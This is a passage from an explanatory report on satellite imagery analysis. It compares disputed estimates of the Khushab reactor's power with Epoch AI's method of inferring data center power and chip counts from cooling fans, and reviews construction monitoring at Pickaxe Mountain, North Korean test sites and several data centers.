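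Cochran therefore said in advance what evidence would settle the argument. If Pakistan built another row of 8 to 16 cooling cells, each covering about 70 square meters, that would be strong evidence for a reactor of 50 to 100 MWt. A reactor of 1,000 MWt would need a different kind of cooling system, perhaps two towers, each 30 m in diameter, because cooling it would take more than 120 cells like those at the first reactor. Cochran expected the answer in a year or two.

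### What Pakistan built

Mian, Nayyar and Rajaraman (2009), in *Exploring Uranium Resource Constraints on Fissile Material Production in Pakistan*, compared images of the two Pakistani reactors and found that both had identical rows of eight cooling towers, each about 5 m in diameter. The second reactor also had a few towers of a different design, which added at most about 20% to the area and might have had another purpose. Cochran's method therefore gives the second reactor a limit of 54 to 67 MWt, or up to about 81 MWt with the extra towers.

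Mian and colleagues also used Pakistan's uranium supply as a check that didn't depend on images. To make plutonium suitable for weapons, operators have to remove the fuel after a short time, so the reactor uses a lot of uranium. A 50 MWt reactor running 70% of the time needs about 13 tons a year. Sanctions prevented Pakistan from importing uranium for weapons, and it was mining about 40 tons a year, enough for three such reactors with almost nothing left for enrichment.

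On the same assumptions, a 1,000 MWt reactor would need about 255 tons of uranium a year, more than six times what Pakistan mined. This objection is more convincing than any based on the ring, and anyone could have raised it in July 2006, because the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the IAEA had been publishing estimates of Pakistan's uranium production for years.

The Institute lowered its estimate once the towers were visible. In September 2008 it put the power of the second reactor, and of a third under construction beside it, at "about 100 megawatts or more," according to Dawn's *Pakistan-India nuclear arms race feared* (2008). Together the two could supply 8 to 10 bombs a year, whereas two years earlier the Institute had expected 40 to 50 a year from the second reactor alone.

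In April 2009, *Update on Khushab Plutonium Production Reactor Construction Projects in Pakistan* (Albright and Brannan 2009) still described a cylinder in the third reactor, similar to the ring, as the "reactor vessel." That label may be right, because the cooling towers limit the power but don't show what the ring was.

Later estimates are much closer together. *Combining Satellite Imagery and 3D Drawing Tools for Nonproliferation Analysis* (Patton, 2012) used the area of the cooling towers to estimate 40 to 90 MWt for each of the first three reactors. After Pakistan added a fourth, the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM, 2015) estimated that each could make about 10 kg of plutonium a year. *Pakistan's Inventory of Weapon-Grade Uranium and Weapon-Grade Plutonium Dedicated to Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 2015) estimated that Pakistan had made 205 kg of plutonium for weapons in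 total between the 1990s and the end of 2014, about as much as the 2006 report had expected the second reactor to make every year.

Pakistan keeps the power of these reactors secret and lets no inspectors in, so estimates can't be checked against the true figures. But the evidence from the cooling towers, the uranium supply and the American officials all indicates a power far below 1,000 MWt. The evidence is much less decisive about where in that lower range the power falls. Patton's highest figure is more than twice the lowest, even though the towers were clearly visible.

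### From fans to chips

Epoch AI's method is much more like Cochran's cooling check than the Institute's measurement of the ring. The researchers first identify the type of cooling equipment, then count the units and their fans and measure their size. They have compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that, for a given type, these features are a good guide to how much heat a unit can remove. They then calculate the IT power:

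**IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than the computing equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. To estimate the power of the whole facility, the researchers multiply IT power by a factor that is normally 1.2 for very large companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others. It therefore matters whether a published figure refers to IT power or facility power, and companies often don't say.

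The next step is to estimate the number of chips:

**Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)**

The server overhead covers a server's other parts, such as memory and ordinary processors. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers the remaining computing equipment. For non-Nvidia chips, the researchers use a combined factor of 1.74, taken from an Nvidia system. A chip rated at 1 kilowatt would then account for 1.74 kilowatts of IT power.

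Finally, they convert the number of chips into H100-equivalents:

**H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)**

The last number is the maximum speed of one H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, the format Epoch AI believes companies use for most of their largest training runs. Both speeds come from data sheets, so the result is the most the chips could do, and a company may get much less out of them.

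Only the first formula uses the image. The other two depend on which chips the owner installed. When the researchers have to infer this from the owner's purchases, they assume that chips go into service about three months after they are sold.

One building at Google's Omaha data center is a good test of the cooling model. It has seven cooling towers with two large fans each, and from their number and size the model estimates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By an industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to 4,396 watts of cooling, so the permit figure is equivalent to about 211.7 MW.

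144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, which is remarkably close for an estimate based on counting and measuring fans from space.

But 210.5 MW is the cooling capacity, and the building's IT power is much lower. If Google's cooling overhead is no higher than 1.2, the first formula would give an IT power of at least 175 MW, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts it at only 79 MW per building. An analyst who estimated the cooling almost perfectly and then applied the formula would have overstated the IT power by more than a factor of two. Google may have installed spare towers, or allowed for very hot days or for chips that will need more cooling. As at Khushab, cooling capacity sets an upper limit on power, and the owner may operate well below it.

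The choice of chips matters even more at Omaha than it did between New Carlisle and Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that the first building, which opened in April 2024, has a computing capacity of about 40,000 H100-equivalents, and that the third, which opened around the end of June 2026, adds about 111,000. It expects a fifth building to add about 401,000 in 2028. Epoch AI assigns 79 MW to each of these buildings, so the tenfold difference between the first and fifth comes entirely from newer chips.

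### How many chips 100 MW could power

Suppose an analyst has estimated a site's IT power at 100 MW. To estimate how many chips that could support, the analyst can start from a site whose owner has disclosed the types and numbers of its chips. At Colossus 1, the first of xAI's two large sites in Memphis, 100,000 H100s accounted for 139 MW of IT power, or 1.39 kilowatts each, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Adding 30,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips raised the estimated IT power by 62 MW and the estimated computing capacity by 76,000 H100-equivalents. So each B200 uses about 2.07 kilowatts and counts as about 2.5 H100s.

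The table applies these ratios to the 100 MW site. It also shows the results if the estimate of IT power is wrong by a factor of 1.4 or 2 in either direction. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

| Actual IT power | If all the chips are H100s | If all the chips are B200s |
|---|---|---|
| 50 MW (half the estimate) | 36,000 chips | 24,000 chips, or 61,000 H100-equivalents |
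| 71 MW (lower by a factor of 1.4) | 51,000 chips | 35,000 chips, or 88,000 H100-equivalents |
| 100 MW (as estimated) | 72,000 chips | 48,000 chips, or 123,000 H100-equivalents |
| 140 MW (higher by a factor of 1.4) | 101,000 chips | 68,000 chips, or 172,000 H100-equivalents |
| 200 MW (twice the estimate) | 144,000 chips | 97,000 chips, or 245,000 H100-equivalents |

If the analyst knows that the chips are H100s, the 80% range is 51,000 to 101,000, so the top is about twice the bottom. If the chips could be either H100s or B200s, the range is 51,000 to 172,000 H100-equivalents, and the top is more than three times the bottom. The range would be even wider if the chips could also be older than the H100 or newer than the B200.

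An estimate like this can distinguish a 100 MW site from a 20 MW or 500 MW one. It would be a poor way to check whether a company had stayed below a limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents, because the true figure could easily be on either side of that limit.

### How large the errors are

When Epoch AI launched its database, it said it could estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins." That seems fair for sites where the researchers also have permits or company figures, but estimates from images alone have wider margins.

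According to product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on operating conditions. For Omaha, the estimate works out at about 15 MW per fan. As a rough comparison, scaling that down for the slightly smaller fans at Khushab would give about 99 MW for the eight cells at Pakistan's second reactor, while the old Russian figures give 54 to 67 MWt. Both calculations use the same fan count but assume different capacities per fan.

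Epoch AI says it hasn't seen errors as large as a factor of two in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost perfect. In others, it used a different kind of reference value, such as an estimate of IT power based on the number of chips, and the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that value.

These results are encouraging, but they aren't an independent test, because the researchers adjusted the model using some of the same data, and the largest error was bigger before the adjustment. A fairer test would be to publish estimates for new sites before their owners disclose the true figures. Even if the 80% figure is right, one estimate in five will be off by more than a factor of 1.4, or about 19 on a list of 96 sites.

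The estimates for Colossus 1 were less precise. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations from the cooling equipment gave a range of about 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. This site was harder than most because it had both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, and the owner was replacing the chillers with the towers. By February 2026 all the chillers were disconnected or gone. An analyst who added up everything visible the previous autumn might have counted some equipment that was being phased out.

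Epoch AI now estimates the IT power of Colossus 1 at 340 MW. In May 2026 Anthropic, which had agreed to use the whole site, said the site had more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips. Epoch AI had counted 230,000. The figures are close, but Epoch AI's count relies on what Elon Musk had disclosed about the chips, so the match is very little evidence of how accurately anyone can estimate a data center's capacity from its fans.

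Analysts can also check capacity against the electricity supply. The Memphis utility had said that one of the site's new substations would supply about 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists noticed that another substation was about the same size and inferred that it would also supply about 150 MW, for a total of around 300 MW. The utility had already announced an additional 150 MW, so this example shows how the method works but doesn't really test it. The inference also depended on the utility's figure for the first substation.

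Epoch AI had the most evidence at the Stargate site in Abilene, where it compared six estimates of the total power per building. Some were direct reports of power capacity, and others were based on the cooling equipment or the number of chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. The highest is only 37% above the lowest, a much narrower range than the cooling at Colossus gave. The improvement came from having several kinds of evidence, which a sharper image of the fans would not have provided.

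Such evidence is often missing outside the United States, and even a permit can be misleading. Backup generators used to be a good indication of a site's peak power, but at the largest AI data centers, generator capacity is increasingly well below peak power. The cooling model doesn't work for Amazon's fanless buildings.

### The wrong kind of cooling

Epoch AI's margins of error probably apply only when the researchers have correctly identified the cooling equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, they first mistook the outdoor units for evaporative cooling towers. The model for such towers produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The researchers later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. Evaporating water removes heat much more effectively than blowing air over pipes, so a formula for cooling towers greatly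 overestimates the capacity of air-cooled equipment.

The mistake resembles the one the Institute probably made at Khushab. In both cases the analysts measured a real object, misidentified it, and used a calculation meant for something else. A more accurate measurement would not have helped, because a ring 4.8 m across instead of 5 m could still have been either a vessel or a shield.

The Institute would have done better to give two estimates in July 2006, one for each possible identification of the ring, so that readers knew the answer depended on what the ring was. If it was the vessel, the power could be anything from a few hundred megawatts to over 1,000. If it was a shield, the power was probably below 100. A normal margin of error would not have helped, because even "1,000 MWt, give or take a factor of two" could have been far off.

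The main difference is that Epoch AI's researchers could see that their result was implausible, because 1.5 gigawatts was clearly above the practical limit on power use for a data center of that size. The size of a reactor building does not provide a similar check, as Cochran and the Institute agreed. The hall of one Savannah River reactor was probably smaller than Dhruva's, although the Savannah River reactors eventually reached more than 20 times Dhruva's power.

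The Institute had other warnings, including two in its own report. Albright and Brannan estimated that the new reactor could need 100 to 150 tons of heavy water, while the plant at Khushab could make about 13 tons a year. At that rate, filling the reactor would take roughly 8 to 12 years, even if the first reactor needed none. They also doubted that Pakistan could extract the plutonium from so much used fuel. They thought these shortages might explain the slow pace of construction, but the shortages were also good reasons to suspect that the reactor was smaller than they had estimated.

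Some mistakes produce plausible estimates, so researchers can't rely on an absurd result to reveal them. If Epoch AI had made the opposite error and mistaken cooling towers for air-cooled units, its estimate would have been too low. A low estimate for a large building is easy to believe because the owner might not have filled it yet. For some sites, Epoch AI now identifies the exact type of cooling from video and thermal images taken by drones, which nobody could safely have flown at Khushab.

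## Following construction and activity at a known site

Analysts compare images of the same site from different dates to find out whether a plant is finished and whether it has started operating. Even a perfect capacity estimate would not show either.

Construction is easier to follow than operation because it leaves lasting marks. A foundation poured under cloud cover will still be there when the sky clears, so an analyst who misses a few weeks of images mostly loses some precision about dates. Operation often leaves no lasting marks. For example, a truck at a tunnel entrance may be gone within the hour.

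### Reading two dates

If one image shows bare desert and the next shows a road, analysts can date the start of the road only to the period between them. Epoch AI gets new filings and images only occasionally, so it treats each milestone in its construction timelines as the earliest point at which a site probably reached a given amount of power.

Two images can also differ when nobody has built anything. Winter shadows hid two tunnel entrances at North Korea's nuclear test site in February 2014, according to 38 North's *North Korea’s Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2014). Snow can hide a road, or show that the road is in use if someone has cleared it.

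The Federation of American Scientists suggests tracking data center construction through a standard sequence of stages. Builders clear the site, lay out the hall, pour foundations, put up a steel frame, and add the roof and outer walls. Then they install cooling equipment and substations. The last stage is commissioning, when engineers test the building and bring it into service. The earlier stages are largely visible from above, but commissioning happens almost entirely indoors.

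Satellite images are a good way to check whether an announced project is being built. Sightline Climate, a research firm, estimated that only about 5 of the roughly 12 gigawatts of data center capacity expected in the United States in 2026 were under construction. SemiAnalysis, which sells forecasts of data center capacity, disputed this estimate. Using a model trained on hundreds of thousands of satellite images, it found more than 5 gigawatts under construction at the two largest cloud companies alone.

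### Counting vehicles

In 2020 Iran began digging into a mountain about 2 km south of its enrichment plant at Natanz. Arelena Shala and Katharine Leede, two Stanford students, studied the new site for a class on arms control and published their findings in *Jane's Intelligence Review*. CISAC's *A class project shines new light on an Iranian nuclear facility* describes how they did it.

They narrowed the start of construction to between August 30 and September 14, 2020. Software from the company Orbital Insight then counted vehicles in 84 satellite images from May 2018 to May 2021, in a parking lot outside the main plant and at a construction support area for the new site. In the three months after construction began, the number of vehicles at the new site rose ninefold.

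The software probably missed some vehicles and counted some things that weren't vehicles, but a rise that large would still show up despite many such errors. The starting number matters more, because a rise from 2 vehicles to 18 would be much weaker evidence than a rise from 20 to 180. CISAC's account doesn't give the counts.

The students also had "burst" images, which a satellite takes in quick succession during a single pass. When they joined these into an animation, they saw vehicles moving back and forth over a short distance in front of a tunnel. They inferred that the vehicles were probably leveling the road so that Iran could move something heavy inside. Leveling is a reasonable reading of the movement, but the heavy object is more of a guess, since builders level roads for many reasons.

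Shala and Leede concluded with high confidence that Iran was building a facility to assemble advanced centrifuges. Iran had already announced such a facility near Natanz, and the images confirmed construction there. The stated purpose came from the Iranian government and could not have been determined by counting vehicles.

Counting vehicles is also a poor way to detect rare events. Suppose a truck makes a two-hour delivery once a week, at random times. Any one image has about a 1.2% chance of showing it, and 84 images have only about a 63% chance of showing at least one delivery. If the truck always comes at night, ordinary images will never show it.

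A single sighting is harder still to interpret. In 2019, after a summit between President Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un failed, analysts at 38 North saw vehicles and equipment near the enrichment plant at Yongbyon. These could have been a sign that North Korea was stepping up its nuclear work, but trucks also visit enrichment plants for routine reasons, such as delivering spare parts or bringing workers to fix the plumbing. The analysts wrote that the purpose of the vehicles and equipment was "unclear," according to The World.

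Joel Wit, who founded 38 North, told The World that the North Koreans know when satellites pass overhead and can time their activities to send a signal or cause confusion. They also read 38 North. A convoy in plain view may therefore have been staged for the satellite.

### Pickaxe Mountain

The mountain that the Stanford students studied is now better known as Pickaxe Mountain. Analysts have followed the site for six years without learning what it is for.

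Pickaxe Mountain's official purpose is to house a centrifuge assembly hall. In July 2020, a fire probably caused by sabotage damaged one at Natanz, and later that year Iran's nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, said the country would build a larger, more modern one inside a nearby mountain. The United States and Israel bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan in June 2025 but not Pickaxe Mountain, possibly because it wasn't yet in use.

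That September, the *Washington Post* reported that Iran had increased its work there. Joseph Rodgers of CSIS told the newspaper that trucks and heavy equipment indicated "continued construction and expansion," according to Kurdistan24's *After U.S. Strikes, Iran Increases Work at Mysterious Underground Site*. In October, CSIS published its own analysis, which compared images from June 30 and September 30 and found that Iran had finished a wall around the whole site. Workers had also extended an eastern and a western tunnel entrance and were covering both with gravel and sand. Rodgers concluded in *CSIS Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity* that Iran had stepped up construction since the strikes.

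The Institute looked at images from the same months and disagreed. In *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025) saw a project in its late stages, continuing much as it had before the war, with "neither an expansion of the site nor an acceleration of activity." They called the *Post*'s headline "hyped up," although the Institute had helped with the article.

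Both groups saw the new wall and the covered entrances, but they disagreed about whether work had sped up. Comparing images from June and September shows how much Iran built in those three months. To tell whether the pace had increased, an analyst also needs to know how much Iran built in the three months before. The Institute had the stronger case on pace because it had an earlier baseline for the wall. An image from late March had shown the wall already well advanced, with gaps on the west side.

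A year later, CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026) re-examined the site with a much longer record, six years of free radar images from the European Sentinel-1 satellites. Flat, undisturbed desert reflects little of the radar pulse back to the satellite and looks dark, while walls, buildings and graded roads look bright. Software compares the brightness of each spot over time and flags changes. The analysts combined the radar results with free Sentinel-2 images, which show bare soil, and sharp commercial images from July 9 and August 9, 2026.

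They found that Iran dug and built heavily from 2020 until April 2024, and that the site was then relatively quiet until January 2026. Since then, the radar has shown heavy use of every road on the site at once. The quiet period includes the summer of 2025, which gives some further support to the Institute's side of the earlier argument, though CSIS noted some changes late that year.

In the latest phase, the radar signal rose while the area of bare soil fell. CSIS took this to mean that Iran had mostly finished excavating and was now fitting out the tunnels and strengthening the entrances. The July image supported this interpretation, showing new concrete on roads and entrances and workers flattening or removing piles of excavated rock. The radar showed no similar change at the Natanz plant next door, which served as a control because a satellite fault or unusual weather would probably have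 affected both sites.

The report's main finding is that road activity at the site was higher in 2026 than at any earlier time. Construction as a whole did not necessarily peak that year, since most of the digging came earlier. Some of the increase may come from the new paving rather than from extra traffic because, as CSIS explains, a hard surface looks brighter than loose ground. Even so, the paving suggests that the site will stay in use.

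The tunnels' depth is less certain. Some public estimates put them 80 to 100 meters underground, based partly on how much rock Iran has dug out. But CSIS points out that a level tunnel produces as much rock as one that slopes down.

### What the images could not settle about Pickaxe Mountain

In July 2026 there were reports that Israeli intelligence had told Washington that Iran moved centrifuges and centrifuge parts into the mountain in the autumn of 2025. CSIS said its images could neither confirm nor refute this. It doubted that Iran was enriching uranium there yet, because construction was continuing, security inside the site had not visibly tightened, and all the vehicles seemed to be for building work. That July, Albright (2026) also judged in *What to Know About Pickaxe Mountain* that the site was not yet operational.

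This is sensible evidence against a working enrichment plant but much weaker evidence against storage, because a few truckloads of crated centrifuges could look exactly like a delivery of building supplies.

CSIS considers three purposes likely: the centrifuge assembly hall that Iran announced, an enrichment plant, or workshops for weapons-related work such as making uranium metal. All three need tunnels, thick doors and a wall, so images of these features can't show which one Iran is building. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, also said in September 2025 that satellite images were not enough to show what was happening at the site, and that inspectors should come and see. But Iran was keeping the inspectors out, and it has reportedly never answered the IAEA's requests for information about the site and access to it.

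By November 2026, the IAEA had still not visited any of the bombed nuclear sites since the strikes of June 2025 (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026). Cook reports that Iran had also barred the agency from Pickaxe Mountain while claiming that no nuclear activity was taking place there. In September, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, had said that remote images showed movement at the site but that inspectors did not know what was under way (Israel National News, *IAEA confirms signs of activity at Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site*, 2026), which put the agency in roughly the same position as the think tanks.

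On June 17, 2026, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in which Iran promised to "maintain the current status quo of its nuclear program." Images from late June showed vehicles on the roads to the western entrances, according to Ynet's *Iran's 'insurance policy'?* (2026), and CSIS found that construction continued at a high rate while the memorandum was in force. Whether this broke the promise depends on whether "status quo" meant the state of the site or the pace of work on it. If the memorandum had banned construction, the images would have shown a violation.

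The Jerusalem Post's *Pickaxe Mountain will be target if US strikes Iran again* reports that Trump said on November 26 that the United States would "absolutely" hit Pickaxe Mountain if it attacked Iran again, but added that "we haven't seen any real activity there." This may not contradict CSIS. Its latest sharp image was from August, so work could have slowed in the autumn, or Trump may have meant nuclear work, which CSIS hadn't seen either. American intelligence has better satellites than any think tank, so the remark deserves some weight, but "real activity" is too vague to check.

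### Warnings of a nuclear test

North Korea's third nuclear test, on February 12, 2013, is often cited as a success for this kind of monitoring. PBS NewsHour's *Google Earth Keeps Watch on World's Nuclear Sites* (2013) reported that day that on February 3 the Institute had "predicted" the test from satellite images.

The Institute's own report, *Monitoring Activity at Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (Albright and Avagyan, 2013), was more carefully worded. A January 28 image showed roads and grounds cleared of snow around two of the site's tunnels. Albright and Avagyan wrote that the images "do not reveal whether a test is imminent," but that the activity justified concern that one would happen soon. At the southern tunnel, which most analysts expected North Korea to use, they saw no obvious change in activity that pointed to an imminent test.

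The best reason to expect a test was North Korea's announcement on January 24 that it intended to carry out a third one. The images supported this by showing that the site was ready. 38 North's *Update on Preparations for a Possible Third Nuclear Test at Punggye-ri* (2013) had estimated in January that the country could test within "a few weeks or less" of an order. It also described a pile of material near the southern tunnel that had appeared by December 24 and shrunk by January 23. The material might have been for sealing the tunnel, which crews do before a detonation, though 38 North said there were other explanations.

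Before North Korea's 2013 nuclear test, analysts correctly judged that a test was likely within weeks, but they were mostly wrong about where. 38 North's *Update on the North Korean Nuclear Test Site* (2013), which used an image from February 7, described the southern tunnel as the possible test location, but this was probably the wrong tunnel. 38 North's *North Korea's Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2013), published that December, places the test in the western area, which had been dormant for much of 2012 before a burst of activity began in December 2012. Albright and Avagyan had already noticed traffic at the western tunnel and said North Korea might reuse it.

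Forecasts that nothing will happen are easier to get right. In December 2013, 38 North saw no sign of test preparations and said North Korea had no plan to test for at least a few months. North Korea didn't test again until January 2016. But it had tested only three times in seven years, so anyone who predicted no test in the next few months at a random moment would usually have been correct. 38 North also thought signs of a test could appear four to six weeks ahead, but such signs are useful only if someone gets a clear image in that time.

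With funding from the British government, Open Nuclear Network studied four nuclear test sites between July 2023 and March 2024: Punggye-ri in North Korea, Nevada in the United States, Novaya Zemlya in the Russian Arctic, and Lop Nur in western China. Its *Strengthening Nuclear Test Ban Monitoring and Verification* reports maintenance at all four sites but no sign of preparations for an imminent test. At Lop Nur, China was digging a new horizontal tunnel and drilling vertically, for reasons that remained unclear.

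The study could not rule out very small experiments. In a subcritical experiment, scientists use explosives to squeeze nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. A small supercritical experiment does start one, but releases very little energy. The difference matters because the 1996 test ban treaty, which has not entered into force, forbids nuclear explosions of any size. Both kinds of experiment can take place in existing tunnels with hardly any visible preparation. Open Nuclear Network found it nearly impossible to tell from images alone whether a tunnel in Nevada was being used for conventional explosives or for such nuclear experiments.

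Even a full-scale test might come with little warning. Open Nuclear Network thought North Korea might need no major extra work before testing at Punggye-ri. Analysts can't learn much from seeing that a site is ready today if it is always nearly ready.

### The steel frame at Ajman

Data center companies also make announcements, which an analyst can sometimes prove wrong with dated images. The Federation of American Scientists tested this on Khazna's data center in Ajman, a 100 MW project with 20 halls, using eight free images from May 2024 to November 2025.

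The first announcement was accurate. Khazna said on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and a dark line across it. A sharper image from a month later shows that the line was the beginning of a paved road.

Khazna claimed on April 21, 2025, that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from April 3 casts doubt on this because it shows large stretches of bare ground where the eastern part of the hall would stand. The builders could in theory have built the rest in the intervening 18 days, but in images from May 28 and June 10 they still seem to be laying concrete over the base of the building. In an image from August 22, four months after the announcement, the metal frame was only nearing completion and part of the eastern end was still exposed.

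The phrase "steel structures" could, however, include parts that were not yet at the site. For example, the press office might have called the structures complete once a factory had finished making the steel. The images show that the frame wasn't standing in April, but that isn't enough to show that Khazna lied.

The schedule is a clearer case. In October 2024 Khazna said the data center would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. The Federation of American Scientists notes that most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Counting from Khazna's announcement, that would mean a date between April 2026 and April 2027. By the summer of 2025, the images also made the original date look impossible. Khazna had already changed it that April, in the same press release that made the doubtful claim about steel, to December 2026 for completion of the first phase.

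### The pause at Fairwater

In January 2025 Microsoft paused early work on the second phase of its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, saying it was considering how "recent changes in technology" might affect the design. Work restarted and then stopped again by March, this time without an explanation, according to WPR's *Microsoft pauses construction on parts of Mount Pleasant site again* (2025). Work on the first phase continued throughout.

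The timing made people suspicious, because a report that February from the investment bank TD Cowen said Microsoft had canceled leases with at least two data center operators and might have more capacity than it needed. Whether Microsoft was redesigning the project or cutting back, the same 900 acres of partly prepared ground would have sat idle.

A later image helped to distinguish between these explanations. ENR's *Microsoft Pauses Construction of Portions of $3.3B Wisconsin Data Center* had identified the paused land as Areas 2 and 3A. By May 2026, workers in Area 2 had replaced the ground preparation for the original design with preparation for a new nine-building plan, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026). This fits Microsoft's explanation well. Microsoft could still have had a surplus in early 2025 and changed its mind, but it clearly did not give up on the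 site.

The public learned about this pause from Microsoft. An analyst could probably have found it in free images, since earthmoving over 900 acres is easy to see at 10 m resolution, but would have needed images from a series of dates. With sharp images every four months, an analyst could miss a stop of several weeks. Aterio, the data company that led Epoch AI to the Goodnight site, says it has detected a longer pause elsewhere. According to Construction Owners' *Microsoft Data Center Construction Restarts in North Carolina* (2026), Aterio's satellite analysis showed work resuming at three Microsoft sites in early 2026 after about seven months of limited movement.

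### Is the building running?

The first building at Fairwater looked finished months before it started running. Its cooling equipment and backup generators all looked complete in an image from September 26, 2025. The whole building looked complete on January 28, 2026, but Microsoft's announcements indicated that it was not fully operational. Citing a post by Microsoft on X, Epoch AI dates the start of operation to April 16, more than six months after the cooling equipment looked complete.

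In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that the site would start operating in March, so it read the construction well. But the exact start date depends on what counts as "operational." Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April that the site was "going live ahead of schedule," but The Energy Mag's *Microsoft’s $3.3B Fairwater AI Data Center Goes Live Ahead of Schedule* (2026) noted that Microsoft had not clarified whether it was running any workloads there. In June, Microsoft announced that the first facility was fully operational.

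Thermal images could narrow this gap, because a data center's coolers should warm up when its chips start working. The Federation of American Scientists left thermal images to future research, and the evidence here comes from companies that sell such images.

SynMax's *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* (2026) describes a drone flight over Fairwater on August 20, 2026. At one hall, some sections of the coolers were clearly warmer than others, which SynMax took as a sign that the hall was running below full power. Sunlight alone would not easily explain why one bank of identical coolers was warmer than the next, although the sun was high and had warmed the roofs and concrete.

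A second hall gave no strong heat signal. SynMax attributed this to the position of the cooling units on the sides of the building, and relied on Microsoft's announcement that the hall was running. SynMax may well be right, but it treated warm cooling units as evidence of operation without treating the lack of a signal as evidence against it, so the flight did not test whether the second hall was running.

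Warm coolers don't show how much power a building uses. A thermal camera measures surface temperature, and a cooler with fast fans can remove more heat than a warmer one with slow fans. SynMax lists the two halls at 114 MW combined, while Epoch AI estimates 369 MW of IT power for what appears to be the same first facility. The thermal images don't show which figure is closer.

A building can also give off heat before it contains any chips. Engineers often test the cooling with load banks, which are essentially large electric heaters, before they install expensive servers. An empty hall may therefore appear to be in use for a week or two.

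Drones need someone nearby and permission to fly, so satellites would be more useful for sites abroad. The British company SatVu advertises thermal satellite images with a resolution of 3.5 m. Its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that such images can often reveal a data center starting up days or weeks before any announcement. At that resolution, one of the large fans at Google's Omaha site would cover less than two pixels, but a row of coolers would be easy to see. The company illustrates its claim with a bitcoin mine in Texas and gives no figures for how often its readings were right. It also says the service works regardless of weather, although clouds block thermal infrared much as they block visible light.

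Even if the thermal method worked as well as its sellers hope, and an analyst could tell on any clear night how hard Fairwater was running, Epoch AI would still have to estimate that the chips are Nvidia B200s. Its entry would still list OpenAI and Microsoft only as "likely" users, and the analyst could not tell from the heat whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions.

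## Checking an analysis and correcting mistakes

Independent analysts don't need anyone's approval to publish a report. Mistakes come to light if a rival objects or new evidence appears, and no group is known to track how often that happens. Epoch AI shows in unusual detail how it reaches its estimates, but so far few others publish estimates that could be compared with its own.

### Checks before publication

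Krawec's guide for new analysts divides the work into four steps, which can overlap or change order. The first is to gather context. Before interpreting images of China's CFR-600 plant, Krawec looked up the parts of a sodium-cooled reactor, the usual size of its building and the site's history. The second is to choose images, with a reason for each. Krawec wanted one from 2025 to show the plant's current state, and one from late 2022, when the second reactor building was still open.

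In the third step, the analyst compares what is visible with what such a plant should have, allowing for shadows, season and camera angle. In the last step, the analyst draws conclusions from both the images and the other sources. One of the older images helped here because it showed the outline of the reactor vessel, so the identification didn't depend on a domed roof alone. But a view into an open building doesn't guarantee a correct identification, as the dispute over the ring at Khushab showed.

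Krawec also wants every annotated image to include its date, its source and a north arrow. These details make it much easier for a skeptic to find the same image and re-examine it.

Analysts should also state their confidence, with words such as "possible," "probable" and "likely." These words help, but the guide attaches no numbers to them. One analyst may use "likely" to mean 60% and another to mean 90%, and a reader can't tell whether "probable" is stronger than "likely."

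None of the four steps involves showing the work to someone else. Krawec recommends comparing an image with others of the same site, which catches some mistakes. But an analyst who has already decided what a building is may well read the others the same way.

Rival groups fill some of this gap after publication. Cochran challenged the Institute over Khushab, Heinonen challenged the identification of Kangson, and the Institute challenged CSIS over the pace of work at Pickaxe Mountain. They could all use evidence that others could obtain. Rebuttals can also be wrong, and Heinonen's probably was on its main point. Rivals check only the reports they care about, so a mistake about an obscure site could go uncorrected for years.

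### Geo4Nonpro, a crowd of experts

In 2016 the James Martin Center invited a "curated" crowd to study satellite images on a website and mark what they saw (Hanham, 2016, *Announcing Geo4Nonpro!*). The center wanted rocket scientists, architects and hydrologists as well as the usual policy experts. A separate in-house team would analyze each site, and at the end of the year the center would report whether the crowd had done better.

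*Geo4Nonpro 2.0* (Hanham, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) reports that the center invited 526 experts and 237 (45%) joined. The pilot covered seven sites, including North Korea's nuclear test site and an Iranian missile test site at Shahrud. *Geo4nonpro.org* (Hanham, Dill and colleagues, 2017) reports that the crowd identified objects well at all seven sites, but leaves open whether the crowd could draw overall conclusions as an analyst would. The paper's summary gives no score for either the crowd or the in-house team.

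The pilot mostly tested identifying what is visible in an image, which is easier than interpreting it. At Khushab, everyone could see a metal ring, and the dispute was over what it implied about the reactor's power.

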